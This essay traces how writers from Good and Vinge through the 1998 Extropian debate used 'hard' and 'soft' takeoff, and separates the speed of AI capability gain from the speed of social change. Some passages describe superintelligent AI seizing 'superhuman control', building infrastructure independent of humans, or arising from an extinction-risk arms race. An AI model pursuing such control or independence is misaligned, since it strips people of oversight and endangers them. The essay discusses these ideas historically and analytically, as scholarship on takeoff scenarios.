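# Speed of transition to superhuman intelligence versus speed of social change

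## Two speeds that one phrase can name

In writing about artificial intelligence, a "takeoff" is the transition from machines roughly as capable as people to machines far more capable, along with its effects on the world. A "hard takeoff" finishes within hours, days or weeks, while a "soft takeoff" takes years or decades. Singularity and transhumanist writers were using both terms in the 1990s, and people who work on AI still use them. But writers never settled whether the terms describe how long machines take to become much more intelligent than any person, or how long society takes to become something its present members would hardly recognise. Two people could both expect the machines to change in a week and society to change over thirty years, yet disagree about whether a hard takeoff is coming.

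**Capability speed** is how quickly AI moves from human-level to superhuman ability. **Social speed** is how quickly the economy, institutions and daily life change once superhuman ability exists. Human-level AI can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a human can. Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is well beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In the simplest case, society is reshaped after superintelligence arrives.

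None of the three dates is sharp, because machines overtake people at some skills long before others. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online notes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a human at many of them, and may look more superhuman than human. The notes also consider a looser standard, on which the machine only has to compete with a human and can have some superhuman talents and some gaps, but they report that few people use it because it is hard to define. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, so a test based on price might count a microscope as superhuman.

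Uncertainty about the starting date matters more for predictions of a fast transition than for predictions of a slow one. A prediction that the jump will take a week needs a starting date accurate to within a day or so, but the approach to human level may stretch over years. The end of the social change is even harder to date. Reasonable people could disagree by decades about when electricity reshaped society, depending on whether they chose the opening of the first power stations or the point when most homes had a socket.

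### Two invented worlds

In a hypothetical scenario we can call the fast-jump world, a laboratory finishes a human-level system on 1 March 2040. The system improves its own software, and by 8 March it outclasses every living scientist, engineer and strategist. Society changes much more slowly. By summer the system has designed new medicines and power stations, but the medicines still need trials and the power stations still need land, permits and concrete. Schools, courts and ministries adopt the technology one at a time, some reluctantly. It takes until 2070 for society to change so much that a visitor from 2040 would be lost in it.

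In the slow-climb world, a laboratory also finishes a human-level system on 1 March 2040, but superhuman AI does not arrive until 2050. Each year's systems are somewhat better than the last, and firms and governments put them to work that year. Whole professions shrink in the early 2040s. By 2046, most research laboratories run with a handful of human staff. When the machines pass the best humans at nearly everything, most of the social change has already happened, and the rest takes until 2052.

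In the fast-jump world, AI went from human-level to superhuman in seven days, but somebody who slept through March 2040 would have woken in April to the same job, rent and government. That world had a hard takeoff if the phrase refers to capability, but not if it refers to society. Two historians who agreed on these facts could therefore give opposite answers about whether there was a hard takeoff in 2040, and both be correct, because they were using the phrase differently.

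Which world is faster also depends on the interval measured. The capability transition takes a week in the fast-jump world and ten years in the other. But the whole period from human-level AI to a reshaped society takes thirty years in the fast-jump world and twelve in the other. Any ranking of futures as "fast" or "slow" therefore needs to specify the interval.

The slow-climb world also shows a problem with the definition of social speed. Society there finishes changing only two years after superhuman AI arrives, which is very fast if counted from 2050. Nobody who had lived through the 2040s would call it fast, because the change had already been under way for a decade. The two intervals overlap unless society begins to change only after superhuman AI arrives. When they overlap, a fair account of social speed has to give the date when the change began as well as the date when superhuman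 AI appeared.

The ambiguity also appears in published accounts of takeoff, which stop at different points. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, classifies takeoffs by the ability of the machines, regardless of how soon anyone's life changes. In a moderate takeoff, AI goes from below human level to superhuman "relatively quickly". In a slower one, some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches average human intelligence.

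*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario that people "colloquially" call a hard takeoff, in which an AI rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware, and eventually builds molecular factories and new infrastructure. The phrase therefore covers both a jump in capability and the start of a physical transformation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, was aware of the distinction. Near the beginning of the same paper, he warned readers that an explosion of machine intelligence is "not the same thesis" as a general economic or technological speedup.

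### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about brains and how a machine might represent meaning. The argument itself takes up only a few lines:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
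2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

From this Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument is short, and it is good in the sense that anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails. Most of the later dispute concerns step 3, because a machine might be able to design a better successor while each improvement is harder to achieve than the one before.

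Good's argument gives no duration for any step, although the word "explosion" suggests something sudden. If each round of redesign took five years, machines would still far surpass human intelligence, but doing so would take most of a century. Good also began with a machine already far above the human level, so his argument, taken literally, starts where the climb from human-level to superhuman intelligence ends. To predict capability speed from it, one has to apply the same reasoning earlier, to a machine about as good at designing AI as its own designers are, and then estimate how long each round takes and how much capability it adds.

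The argument has no premise about the pace of social change. All four steps concern machines and what machines can design, and even the line about the last invention is only about inventing. Somebody still has to build the designs, pay for them, permit them and learn to live with them.

Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he wrote that the resulting explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way". His rough date for the machine turned out to be wrong, and he didn't say how long the transformation would take.

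An earlier version, Good's (1959) IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, goes from the explosion to its social effects even more quickly. Good imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine. At that point, he wrote, an explosion "will clearly occur", and after a semicolon the same sentence says that people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The passage does not show whether Good expected a short interval between the explosion and the end of work or had not considered the interval at all. A reader could easily think he had argued for both speeds, when he had argued for at most one.

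### The people who took up the question

In the 1990s much of the discussion moved to the Extropians, a small and unusually talkative group of transhumanists. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, including ageing and the limits of human intelligence. The Extropians took their name from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, and were strongly optimistic about growth and technology. The Observer (1995) sent a reporter to meet some of them in a flat in Culver City, California, who found a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. Max More, then thirty and originally from Bristol, was the group's central figure.

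More had founded a magazine, *Extropy*, which ran to seventeen issues between 1988 and 1996, according to an index on the wiki Reboil. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle were among those who wrote for it. But the Extropians argued mostly by email. They started a mailing list in 1991, and *The Politics of Transhumanism*, a history of the movement's political leanings, says that its following was in the thousands and that most self-described Extropians had never met another. A searchable archive described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 256,000 messages posted over twenty years.

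The list's politics have some bearing on the question of speed. The Extropians promoted the principle of "spontaneous order", their term for coordination that arises from voluntary, decentralised dealings, as in a market. That gave a forum full of programmers a standing interest in how economies work. How far this interest amounted to a creed was contentious. In an email exchange, Bostrom (1997) withdrew his statement that Extropians were the transhumanists who favoured something like anarcho-capitalism, after More objected that the Extropian Principles had never included it.

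Some, but not all, of the singularity writers belonged to this group. Their central figure was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University. In a 1993 essay, he gave the name "the Singularity" to the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Others soon used the word for several different claims. The economist Robin Hanson organised a written debate on Vinge's idea and invited 34 people, including Good. The open discussion that followed took place on the Extropians list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In that debate, More questioned separately whether superintelligence would come quickly and whether the world would then change quickly.

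### Molecular nanotechnology

Many of these people also expected molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposed machinery for building objects atom by atom. Some of their predictions about society seem stranger than they were without this context. The central device is the assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would position atoms or small groups of atoms according to instructions. With the right instructions and raw material, enough assemblers could make nearly anything that chemistry allows, from a computer to a rocket engine. Vinge credited Drexler with "spectacular insights about how far technical improvement may go".

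The large number of assemblers was supposed to come from assemblers building more assemblers. If each one took an hour to copy itself, a single assembler would become more than sixteen million within a day, as long as material and energy held out. A factory would then grow overnight from a speck, whereas an ordinary factory takes years to plan and build. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and the "nanotechnology" in present-day chips and coatings is a different and much more modest technology.

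In the fast-jump world, part of the thirty-year wait came from ordinary construction, which needed land, concrete and machine tools. If the system got assemblers in its second week, much of that part might shrink to days. The medical trials, permits and reluctant ministries would still take as long, unless the assemblers somehow made it possible to do without them.

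## What early writers meant by hard and soft takeoff

Vernor Vinge gave the subject much of its vocabulary, but he never mentioned a takeoff, hard or soft, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that made the Singularity famous. He wrote instead about a runaway, about avalanches and about artefacts that seem to wake up all at once. He also made several remarks about speed, though not all about the speed of the same thing.

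### Vinge before the word

Vinge's best-known remark follows his description of how the Singularity might arrive. Some researchers adjust a few parameters in a model that has never done anything interesting, and to their surprise they get a superhuman mind. Vinge then asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He said he could offer only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and added, "We will be in the Post-Human era." His guess of somewhere between a day and two months concerns the speed of social change, because it covers the time from the first superhuman intelligence to the point when people no longer run the world.

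Vinge's essay describes two short, consecutive intervals. In the first, if people can build a machine equal to a human, he thought, there is little doubt that they can build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter". The second appears in the abstract, which predicts that within thirty years we will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after" that the human era will end. The essay gives a figure only for the second interval.

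Even that figure is imprecise. In three consecutive sentences, Vinge wrote that the old rules might disappear in the blink of an eye, that developments once expected in a million years would likely come in the next century, and that the science-fiction writer Greg Bear had pictured the major changes happening in hours. These timescales can all be true if they measure different things, such as the first shock and its full consequences, but Vinge did not say what each one measured.

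Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983) is about a biotechnologist who injects himself with cells he has made intelligent. The cells rebuild his body and begin to spread. Because the cells do the rebuilding themselves, the world starts to change almost as soon as they become intelligent. Vinge still used the story as his example of a hard takeoff twelve years later.

The essay also describes social change that begins before any superhuman mind exists. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the Singularity approached, eventually causing true technological unemployment. He also thought ideas were already spreading faster. When he began writing, a new idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. Society would therefore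 already be well into its transformation when the "month or two" began.

Two later pieces describe the transition without calling it a takeoff. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Kelly asked Vinge what a cultural singularity would be. Vinge called his own version "very narrow". He said that if we ever make machines as smart as people, we will soon afterwards make smarter ones, or cause them to be made, and that this will end the human era. "Soon" refers to the interval between human-level and superhuman machines. There is no second interval between the arrival of superhuman machines and the end of the human era, because one immediately brings about the other. Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, pictured the era after that as a worldwide reasoning system of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which merge and separate as the work requires. He did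 not say how long the transition would take.

### The terms turn up in 1998

Neither term has an established first use. The earliest datable appearances are in a debate on Vinge's idea that Robin Hanson organised in 1998, and even there the terms seem to be borrowed. In his opening comment, Hanson contrasted the rapid acceleration that Vinge expected with a "soft take-off" taking "about a century". He put both phrases in quotation marks, as he did with Vinge's words elsewhere in the comment, but neither comes from the 1993 essay, the Wired interview or the 1996 piece. They may come from another interview, since Hanson mentioned that Vinge had elaborated on his concept in several, and Max and Natasha More had interviewed Vinge in 1997. The phrases are at least plausibly Vinge's own, because he later put a similar figure in print.

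Vinge used both terms in his replies to the commentators, which were in circulation by 7 September 1998. He defined neither, which suggests that he expected his readers to know them. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" was discouraging people from thinking about superhuman minds. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation and that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death", presumably because there would still be people around with time to act on what they worked out. In his reply to More, he treated a soft takeoff as simply a slow transition, and hoped for one.

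His hard take-off was a grimmer scenario in which two states run military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that whoever succeeds first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, until the race comes down to the last few hours before somebody reaches superintelligence, when both sides take very big risks. Vinge thought this could be an extinction event. The scenario has no period in which society adapts, because society may not survive.

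On the same day, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, restated Vinge's claim as he understood it. Superhuman AIs would appear within the next few decades, and within a few years would transform "themselves and their world" into something very hard for us to imagine. This puts both changes on the same timescale, a few years rather than the two months in the 1993 essay. Hanson noted that Vinge admitted a slower transition was possible. He thought this showed that Vinge was reasonable, but that Vinge still needed an argument that a fast transition was likely.

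Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word more narrowly. In a message of 12 September, he wrote that enhancing human intelligence has "a relatively long takeoff time" because it is a two-stage cycle in which people improve the technology and the technology then improves people. The surgical methods he had in mind needed years of preparation and, to be fully effective, had to begin in infancy. If each round requires a child to grow up and become a researcher, it takes something like twenty-five years. An AI that rewrites itself has a one-stage cycle and avoids this delay. In this message, "takeoff time" refers only to how fast intelligence can raise intelligence, which is capability speed.

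### Three outcomes and a bet

Vinge's fullest statement of the period went to the Extropians list on 16 September, forwarded by Hanson. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, first reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for some years, and its existence would bring forms of progress that are qualitatively harder to understand than those of the past. Then, "for planning purposes", he divided the future into three outcomes:

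- The Singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it.
- We have a hard takeoff.
- We have a soft takeoff.

Vinge listed mechanisms and remarked on how each might go, but he attached no durations to them. He gave AI a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification, or IA, means raising human ability with computers or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. He agreed that IA might be slow to develop, but thought that it might be explosive once it happened, and that it could approach unnoticed by the public through research that seemed unrelated to it. This is about as close as Vinge came in the message to separating two speeds, though they were the speed of the approach to superhuman intelligence and the speed of whatever comes after it.

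The gentlest mechanism was "Metaman", named after Gregory Stock's book about people and machines merging into a global superorganism. Vinge thought it would probably involve a "very 'gentle'" takeoff. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference joking that this version had happened centuries ago. The joke shows how broadly "soft" can apply, since people can live through a sufficiently gradual transition without noticing when it happens.

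Vinge then ranked the outcomes as he would bet on them, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution" first, although he had just said that he hoped for a soft one. He put no Singularity at all second, because we never learn to manage complex software, and IA and Metaman tied for third.

Fine-grained distribution means computing spread through very many small, networked devices rather than one large machine. The 1993 essay had already suggested that if networks reached far enough into everyday objects, our artefacts as a whole might seem to wake. Vinge did not spell out how this route affects the two speeds. In the fast-jump world, the system sat in a laboratory, and everybody else had to adopt its products one ministry at a time. A mind that emerged from devices already installed in homes, vehicles and factories would have much of its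 equipment in place on the first day. It might still need construction and permits for anything new, but it would not have to wait for people to buy those devices.

The second-ranked outcome had a mechanism too. Vinge called it Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, Moore's Law being the regular doubling of what computer hardware can do. Vinge proposed that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware:

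*E* = *k* log *H*

Here *E* is the effectiveness of the software, *H* is the power of the hardware and *k* is a constant. With *k* = 1 and logarithms to base ten, hardware of power 1,000 gives an effectiveness of 3, hardware of power 1,000,000 gives 6, and another thousandfold improvement gives only 9. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce steady progress in what computers can do, with no runaway. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that it was "a bungle" as stated because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. He would bet on Murphy if large projects went on failing and programming remained a kind of deterministic engineering, and on the Singularity if the most powerful systems had to be described in biological terms.

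In the selection of list messages by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson's reply opens with "O.K. Uncle". He had hoped to focus the debate on a specific claim, but concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon that would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but that these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge was not willing to defend them. Hanson was right that the concept left out the speed of the changes. Vinge's first point puts superhuman intelligence a few more years of technical progress away, but neither of his points gives a length for the transition. Only the words "hard" and "soft" referred to its length, and nobody had defined them.

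Two days later Yudkowsky gave his own estimate. He believed that with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and computers as powerful as a human brain, he could produce a mind of "transhuman" scientific ability within five years. The Singularity would then follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". He based that range on what he called an amateur's grasp of fast infrastructures, and relied on Drexler for the physics. Within one week, Yudkowsky had used "takeoff time" for the loop in which minds improve minds, and had separately estimated, without using that term, an interval that begins once the transhuman mind is running. The estimate for that interval depends on nanotechnology, without which the one-hour end of the range has very little support.

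### Hours, decades and who is in control

Vinge's first numerical definitions of hard and soft takeoff appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), an anthology reprint of a revised version of his 1993 essay. The revision adds later comments to the original text. One begins "Now in 2003", so the definitions probably date from then too. Vinge called a takeoff hard if "superhuman control" arrives within a few hundred hours. A soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century, which fits the "about a century" that Hanson had put in quotation marks in 1998.

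"Superhuman control" is a third endpoint, somewhere between superhuman intelligence and social change. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and control nothing, as in the fast-jump world on 8 March, when the ministries had not yet decided whether to use it. It could also take control while most people's homes and habits stayed the same. The definition therefore depends on how easily intelligence turns into power, which is a large question to build into a definition.

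Vinge introduced the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" by saying that the value of foresight and planning may depend on which kind we get. A hard takeoff would be very hard to plan for, while a soft one would allow planning and thoughtful experiments. He also returned to his arms race scenario, adding that the equivalent of decades of ordinary espionage might be squeezed into its last few hours.

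### The 2005 talk

Two years later, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) asked how long "the transition through the Singularity" would take. In a soft takeoff it takes years, and people may argue about exactly when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff it takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious precursors. Neither definition covers a transition of six months. Vinge's upper limit for a hard takeoff had fallen from a few hundred hours to about four days, and a soft takeoff now needed only years.

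The complete transition is harder to define. Earlier in the talk, Vinge described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. If the transition is complete when that intellect exists, he was timing the growth of capability. But he also explained the name "Singularity" as a place where the rules profoundly change, and his closest comparison was again the rise of humankind, which continued long after the first unusually intelligent ape was born. If the transition includes this wider change, the fast-jump world has a soft takeoff, because it goes through thirty years of trials, permits and government reluctance. If only the gain in intellect counts, that world has something close to a hard takeoff, although its seven days exceed the limit by almost three.

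Vinge's examples do not settle the matter. He named only Bear's story for the hard takeoff. For the soft takeoff he named two works of non-fiction, *The Singularity Is Near* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and *Robot* by Hans Moravec, and one novel, *Accelerando* by Charles Stross, which follows a family through the change over several generations. Kurzweil expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and dated the Singularity to 2045. He expected people to add machine intelligence to their own during those sixteen years, so capability and society would change together and "soft" could describe both.

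Moravec's scenario is harder to classify. In 1998 Vinge summarised it as a soft takeoff in which old-style humans get the Earth while "hardball competition" rules everywhere else. The speed of social change in that future could vary greatly from place to place. Life on Earth might change gently, by design, while the machines elsewhere went through a century's worth of upheaval every few years. The takeoff is soft for old-style humans partly because something protects them from the rest.

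Vinge objected that a hard takeoff would hardly be a social or technological change, because it would be so abrupt that it resembled a natural disaster, with the kind of warning signs that come before an avalanche or an earthquake. He suggested that the trigger might be an innocent experiment, an accidental marketing success or the climax of an arms race, all of which he thought would make good stories that few people would want to be in. His view seems to conflict with the 1993 essay, which lists symptoms that people could watch for over decades. The avalanche comparison is a fair way to reconcile the two, since people can see snow building up for months without knowing when it will come down.

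Vinge did not think that banning research would help, and proposed encouraging intelligence amplification (IA) instead. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, many of whom had never thought about the Singularity. IA might let them keep up as events approached the runaway, and together with the internet it could allow very large numbers of thoughtful people to follow what was happening and offer advice. Vinge put these proposals under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff", but conceded that IA "might not slow the transition". Its benefit would be some consideration and control while events unfolded. This extends the meaning of "soft" again, from a slow transition to one that people can steer. The two often go together, but a fifty-year transition that nobody can influence is soft only in the first sense.

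Vinge also reported his friend Mike Gannis's argument against IA, that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted that as a real danger. He had raised it himself in 1993, when he admitted that he had hoped IA would prove clearly safer but could no longer say so. Because nobody could ban secret military research, he proposed in 2005 to encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit from it.

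Vinge kept to this view. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that if the transition took years, human actions could do a good deal to shape the outcome. Three years later, in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), he said that paths leading to "a very quick transition (a hard take-off)" were probably dangerous, but he defined the term no further. By then others were repeating the figures from the 2005 talk. The interviewer in 3:AM's *time will tell* described the hard takeoff to Vinge as something that might happen in 100 hours, and the soft one as taking years or decades.

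### The word spreads

Other writers were meanwhile finding the word "singularity" ambiguous. In a letter to a programmers' magazine in March 2000, which he later reposted to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky described how its meaning had shifted from a function that goes to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, to a limit on prediction, and back to infinity. People had started to call almost any graph that shot upwards a singularity, including one of world population. He wanted to keep the word for the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions. He did not propose a separate word for how long the rise would take.

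Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, argued in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) that Vinge's event has no mathematical break in it. He saw the change as continuous, as it was when humans acquired language, when nobody could have pointed to the second at which language became capable of Shakespeare.

Brian Atkins, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, replied in the comments that Templeton was assuming an event slow enough for people to keep up with. In a "hard takeoff" driven by rapid self-improvement, people could look back and identify "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". Atkins was joking about the decimal point but serious about the claim, and his figure would fit under the 100-hour limit that Vinge announced a year later. Self-improvement concerns a machine's capability,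 but "things changed" might mean either that a machine became superhuman in that period or that the world changed. Atkins also said that Vinge had meant the moment when a greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence. If so, the 75.8 hours must either lead up to that moment or follow it, and Atkins did not say which.

Templeton (2008), in *Better word than "singularity"*, proposed calling the singularity "The Takeoff", partly because people who studied the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. He also liked the image of accelerating suddenly and leaving the ground for a new realm. An aircraft's takeoff is only the start of its journey, but Templeton used the word for the whole journey, a change so great that people from before it could not understand the world after it even if someone explained it to them. He worried that "takeoff" might be too mild, and considered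 but rejected "The Upheave".

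## The 1998 exchange that separated the two speeds

In a short comment for Hanson's 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity, Max More divided the transition into two parts and argued that neither would be quick. Ten years later, Templeton proposed "The Takeoff" as a name for the whole transition.

Hanson invited 34 people, and thirteen wrote comments. His published guest list includes the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and two prominent economists, Brad DeLong and Hal Varian, but none of these five contributed. That left Hanson as the only economist among the thirteen, although More had studied economics as well as philosophy.

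Vinge replied to the comments one by one, and open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 19 September. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) passed on Vinge's warning that his university work might make him "slow and/or brief". In *Singularity discussion has begun*, posted when the discussion opened, Hanson (1998) asked people to focus on a few central issues, make clear which claims they were debating, and offer evidence instead of just declaring their beliefs.

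### More's two assumptions

More had already done most of this in his comment. He picked out two assumptions in Vinge's scenario:

1. If anyone achieves human-level AI, superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically.
2. Once greater-than-human intelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

Assumption 1 is about capability speed and assumption 2 is about social speed. More doubted both, and found assumption 2 the harder to believe.

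More's doubts about assumption 1 were unusual. Most people who heard Vinge's idea questioned whether anyone could build human-level AI, but accepted that superintelligence would follow if somebody did. More was sure human-level AI would come. He also expected a weak kind of superhuman ability soon afterwards, because faster hardware would make the same mind think faster, but he thought speed alone would add little. Vinge himself had said that a dog that thought very fast still couldn't play chess. More argued that even a very fast human-level mind would have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. It would also have to wait for the results of its experiments and rely on slower minds for help.

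More also pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make anyone smarter. He saw no reason why AIs should do better. One AI might think much faster than one person, but people can divide a problem among a community of researchers. He concluded that without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, faster thinking would make no major difference, and enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

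The comparison with a community of researchers is weaker than it looks, because dividing up a problem helps only if people can work on the parts at the same time. If each step depends on the result of the previous one, a thousand researchers are hardly faster than one, but a mind that runs a thousand times faster could finish a thousand times sooner if it never had to wait for anything outside itself. More's point about better ideas still holds, since nobody knew whether finding them would take a thousand researcher-years or a million.

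To examine assumption 2, More supposed that a leap well beyond human intelligence did come suddenly, within a few decades. He wrote, "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous." This separates the speed of the leap from the speed of social change, so someone can accept everything Vinge believed about the machines and still expect the world to change gradually.

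More argued that a superintelligence could not do everything just by thinking. It would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other machines. Most of the organisations it dealt with would be slower than it was. As it became part of the economy, it would speed up other processes a little but would mostly have to work at their pace. Physical changes would also take time. More said he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but didn't think he could change the world single-handedly even then.

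More cited computers as evidence. Businesses had used them for decades, but apparent gains in productivity had come only in the previous few years, as companies redesigned their processes around the machines. He expected a similar delay with superintelligence. Its length would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed everyone else. One or a few would hardly accelerate the economy. If superintelligence came from joining people more closely to machines, which he thought was the most likely route, it could spread quickly and have a faster effect.

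More expected physical change to be slow "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence", in which case factories could already build what it designed. This exception removes only the delay in physical work. A superintelligence with excellent robots might still need other people's money and permission to use them. Overall, More forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning that progress would accelerate beyond anything people were used to without becoming nearly vertical. He acknowledged that he might be wrong.

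More called the change "continuous", but his argument needs it to be slow. A world that changes completely in six weeks also changes continuously if it passes through every stage in between. He did say that the old rules would not disappear overnight "or even within years", but he offered no way to estimate how many years. He also did not show that the two speeds he separated are independent, since some of the obstacles he described apply to both. He used the need for cooperation against both assumptions, and waiting for experiments would delay a new medicine as well as a better AI.

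### Vinge's reply

Vinge quoted both assumptions in full but answered neither as More had stated it. On assumption 1, he said More thought the possibility of creating superintelligence was "much more remote" than that of human-level AI. More had questioned only whether the jump from one to the other would be easy and immediate. Vinge then turned to a scenario in which nobody ever builds a human-level machine, because he felt this more conservative view had received little attention. There he introduced Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, his proposed limit on software. That limit bears mainly on whether AI will reach the human level, which More did not doubt.

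Vinge wrote two sentences about Assumption 2, which he labelled "the speed of transition". He said that he had already given his reason for thinking the transition would be "superfast", and added that a slow transition, or soft takeoff, would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He did not mention money, cooperation or organisations.

More had asked how long the world would take to change once superintelligence existed. Vinge replied with a remark about "the transition", which could equally include the climb from the first human-level machine to superintelligence. His reply combined the two intervals again, and he seems not to have noticed that More had separated them. Vinge's 2005 talk still timed a single "complete transition".

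The reason he referred to is in his reply to Nick Bostrom, as Hanson pointed out on the list. Bostrom had used the word "verticality" for extremely fast progress, and Vinge called this a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. His argument was an analogy with the past:

1. Before humans, life adapted by natural selection. This is a kind of simulation, but it runs no faster than the real world, because animals have to live or die to test each design.
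2. Humans can run simulations in their heads, and so adapt several orders of magnitude faster.
3. People are now building devices that can run simulations faster than brains can, so another great speedup is plausible.

The analogy is a reason to expect fast problem-solving, and some of that speed would carry over to the physical world. An engineer who can calculate whether a bridge will stand doesn't have to build it to find out. Good simulations would therefore reduce the wait for experiments, although someone would still have to run enough real experiments to check the simulations' accuracy. The other constraints More described would remain, because someone would still have to pay for the steel and persuade the landowner to sell.

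Yudkowsky (1998) answered assumption 1 directly, which Vinge had not done. In *Human AI to superhuman* (7 September), he called More's doubt "the best objection raised". He argued that the progress of a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, depends on its computing power and how efficiently it uses that power. A more intelligent program, he reasoned, can make its own code more efficient and so get more intelligence from the same hardware. He expected a bottleneck until the program understood its own architecture, followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would start below the human level and quickly pass it.

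Yudkowsky also strengthened More's objection before rejecting it. He noted that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck for every mind. He could imagine an AI stuck there for years if its programmers had already made it so efficient that it had no spare computing power and no easy improvements left. But a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to reach that level. If it then became as efficient as a brain, its old abilities would take up only one per cent of its hardware, and it could use the rest to go further. He guessed that an AI could stay stuck for ten years at most.

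Ten years at the human level would be a slow start to a hard takeoff. Still, More had asked how fast capability would grow, and Yudkowsky's argument was about capability too. He dealt with the rest of the world in half a sentence, predicting that the snap would end at an intelligence "sufficient for rapid infrastructure", such as nanotechnology. He didn't explain in the message how a clever program would get from a design to the first working machine.

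### Infrastructure and the people left behind

The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford thought that most of humanity would take no part in a Singularity. He wrote that any singularity becomes non-singular once there is "a simple resistive term", and that there always is one. The image comes from physics, where the current in an ideal circuit driven at its natural frequency grows without limit, but any resistance makes it level off.

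Benford thought mundane obstacles would hold back any group that tried to race ahead. Nothing works perfectly, so failures of power and support would interrupt its work. The group would also have to protect its necessities from an envious and outraged humanity, and it could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else. Most people would hardly be aware that anything had happened. In this picture, capability can far exceed the human level while the speed of social change stays close to zero.

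Vinge agreed that nothing in his version of the Singularity becomes infinite. He disagreed only with Benford's last point. He thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind.

This is a better answer to More than the one Vinge gave him. A superintelligence with its own mines, power stations and factories would not need anybody's money and could ignore most organisations. But the answer depends heavily on the word "soon". Until the new infrastructure exists, the superintelligence has to use other people's equipment, and More's brakes would apply. Vinge did not say how long this period would last. Even once the machines were independent, they might transform human society or leave it alone.

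Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, asked what happens when only some people have a new technology. If technical change builds on itself and outpaces the spread of knowledge, he argued, differences between groups and individuals will grow. Differences widen even when everyone grows at the same rate. If one country produces 200 units of wealth and another 100, and both double every twenty years, the gap goes from 100 to 200 to 400. The richer country can also afford more scientists and engineers, which may make it grow faster.

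Sandberg saw forces that work the other way, because people trade, read each other's publications and copy what works. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off when most people have them. In 1980s Sweden, almost only the rich had mobile phones, which were nicknamed *yuppienalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one, and owning a phone was no longer a sign of status. New technologies also seemed to be taking less time to go from development to widespread use, but Sandberg warned that this has to be compared with how fast new technologies appear. If phones take five years to spread and something better arrives every year, most people will always be several models behind.

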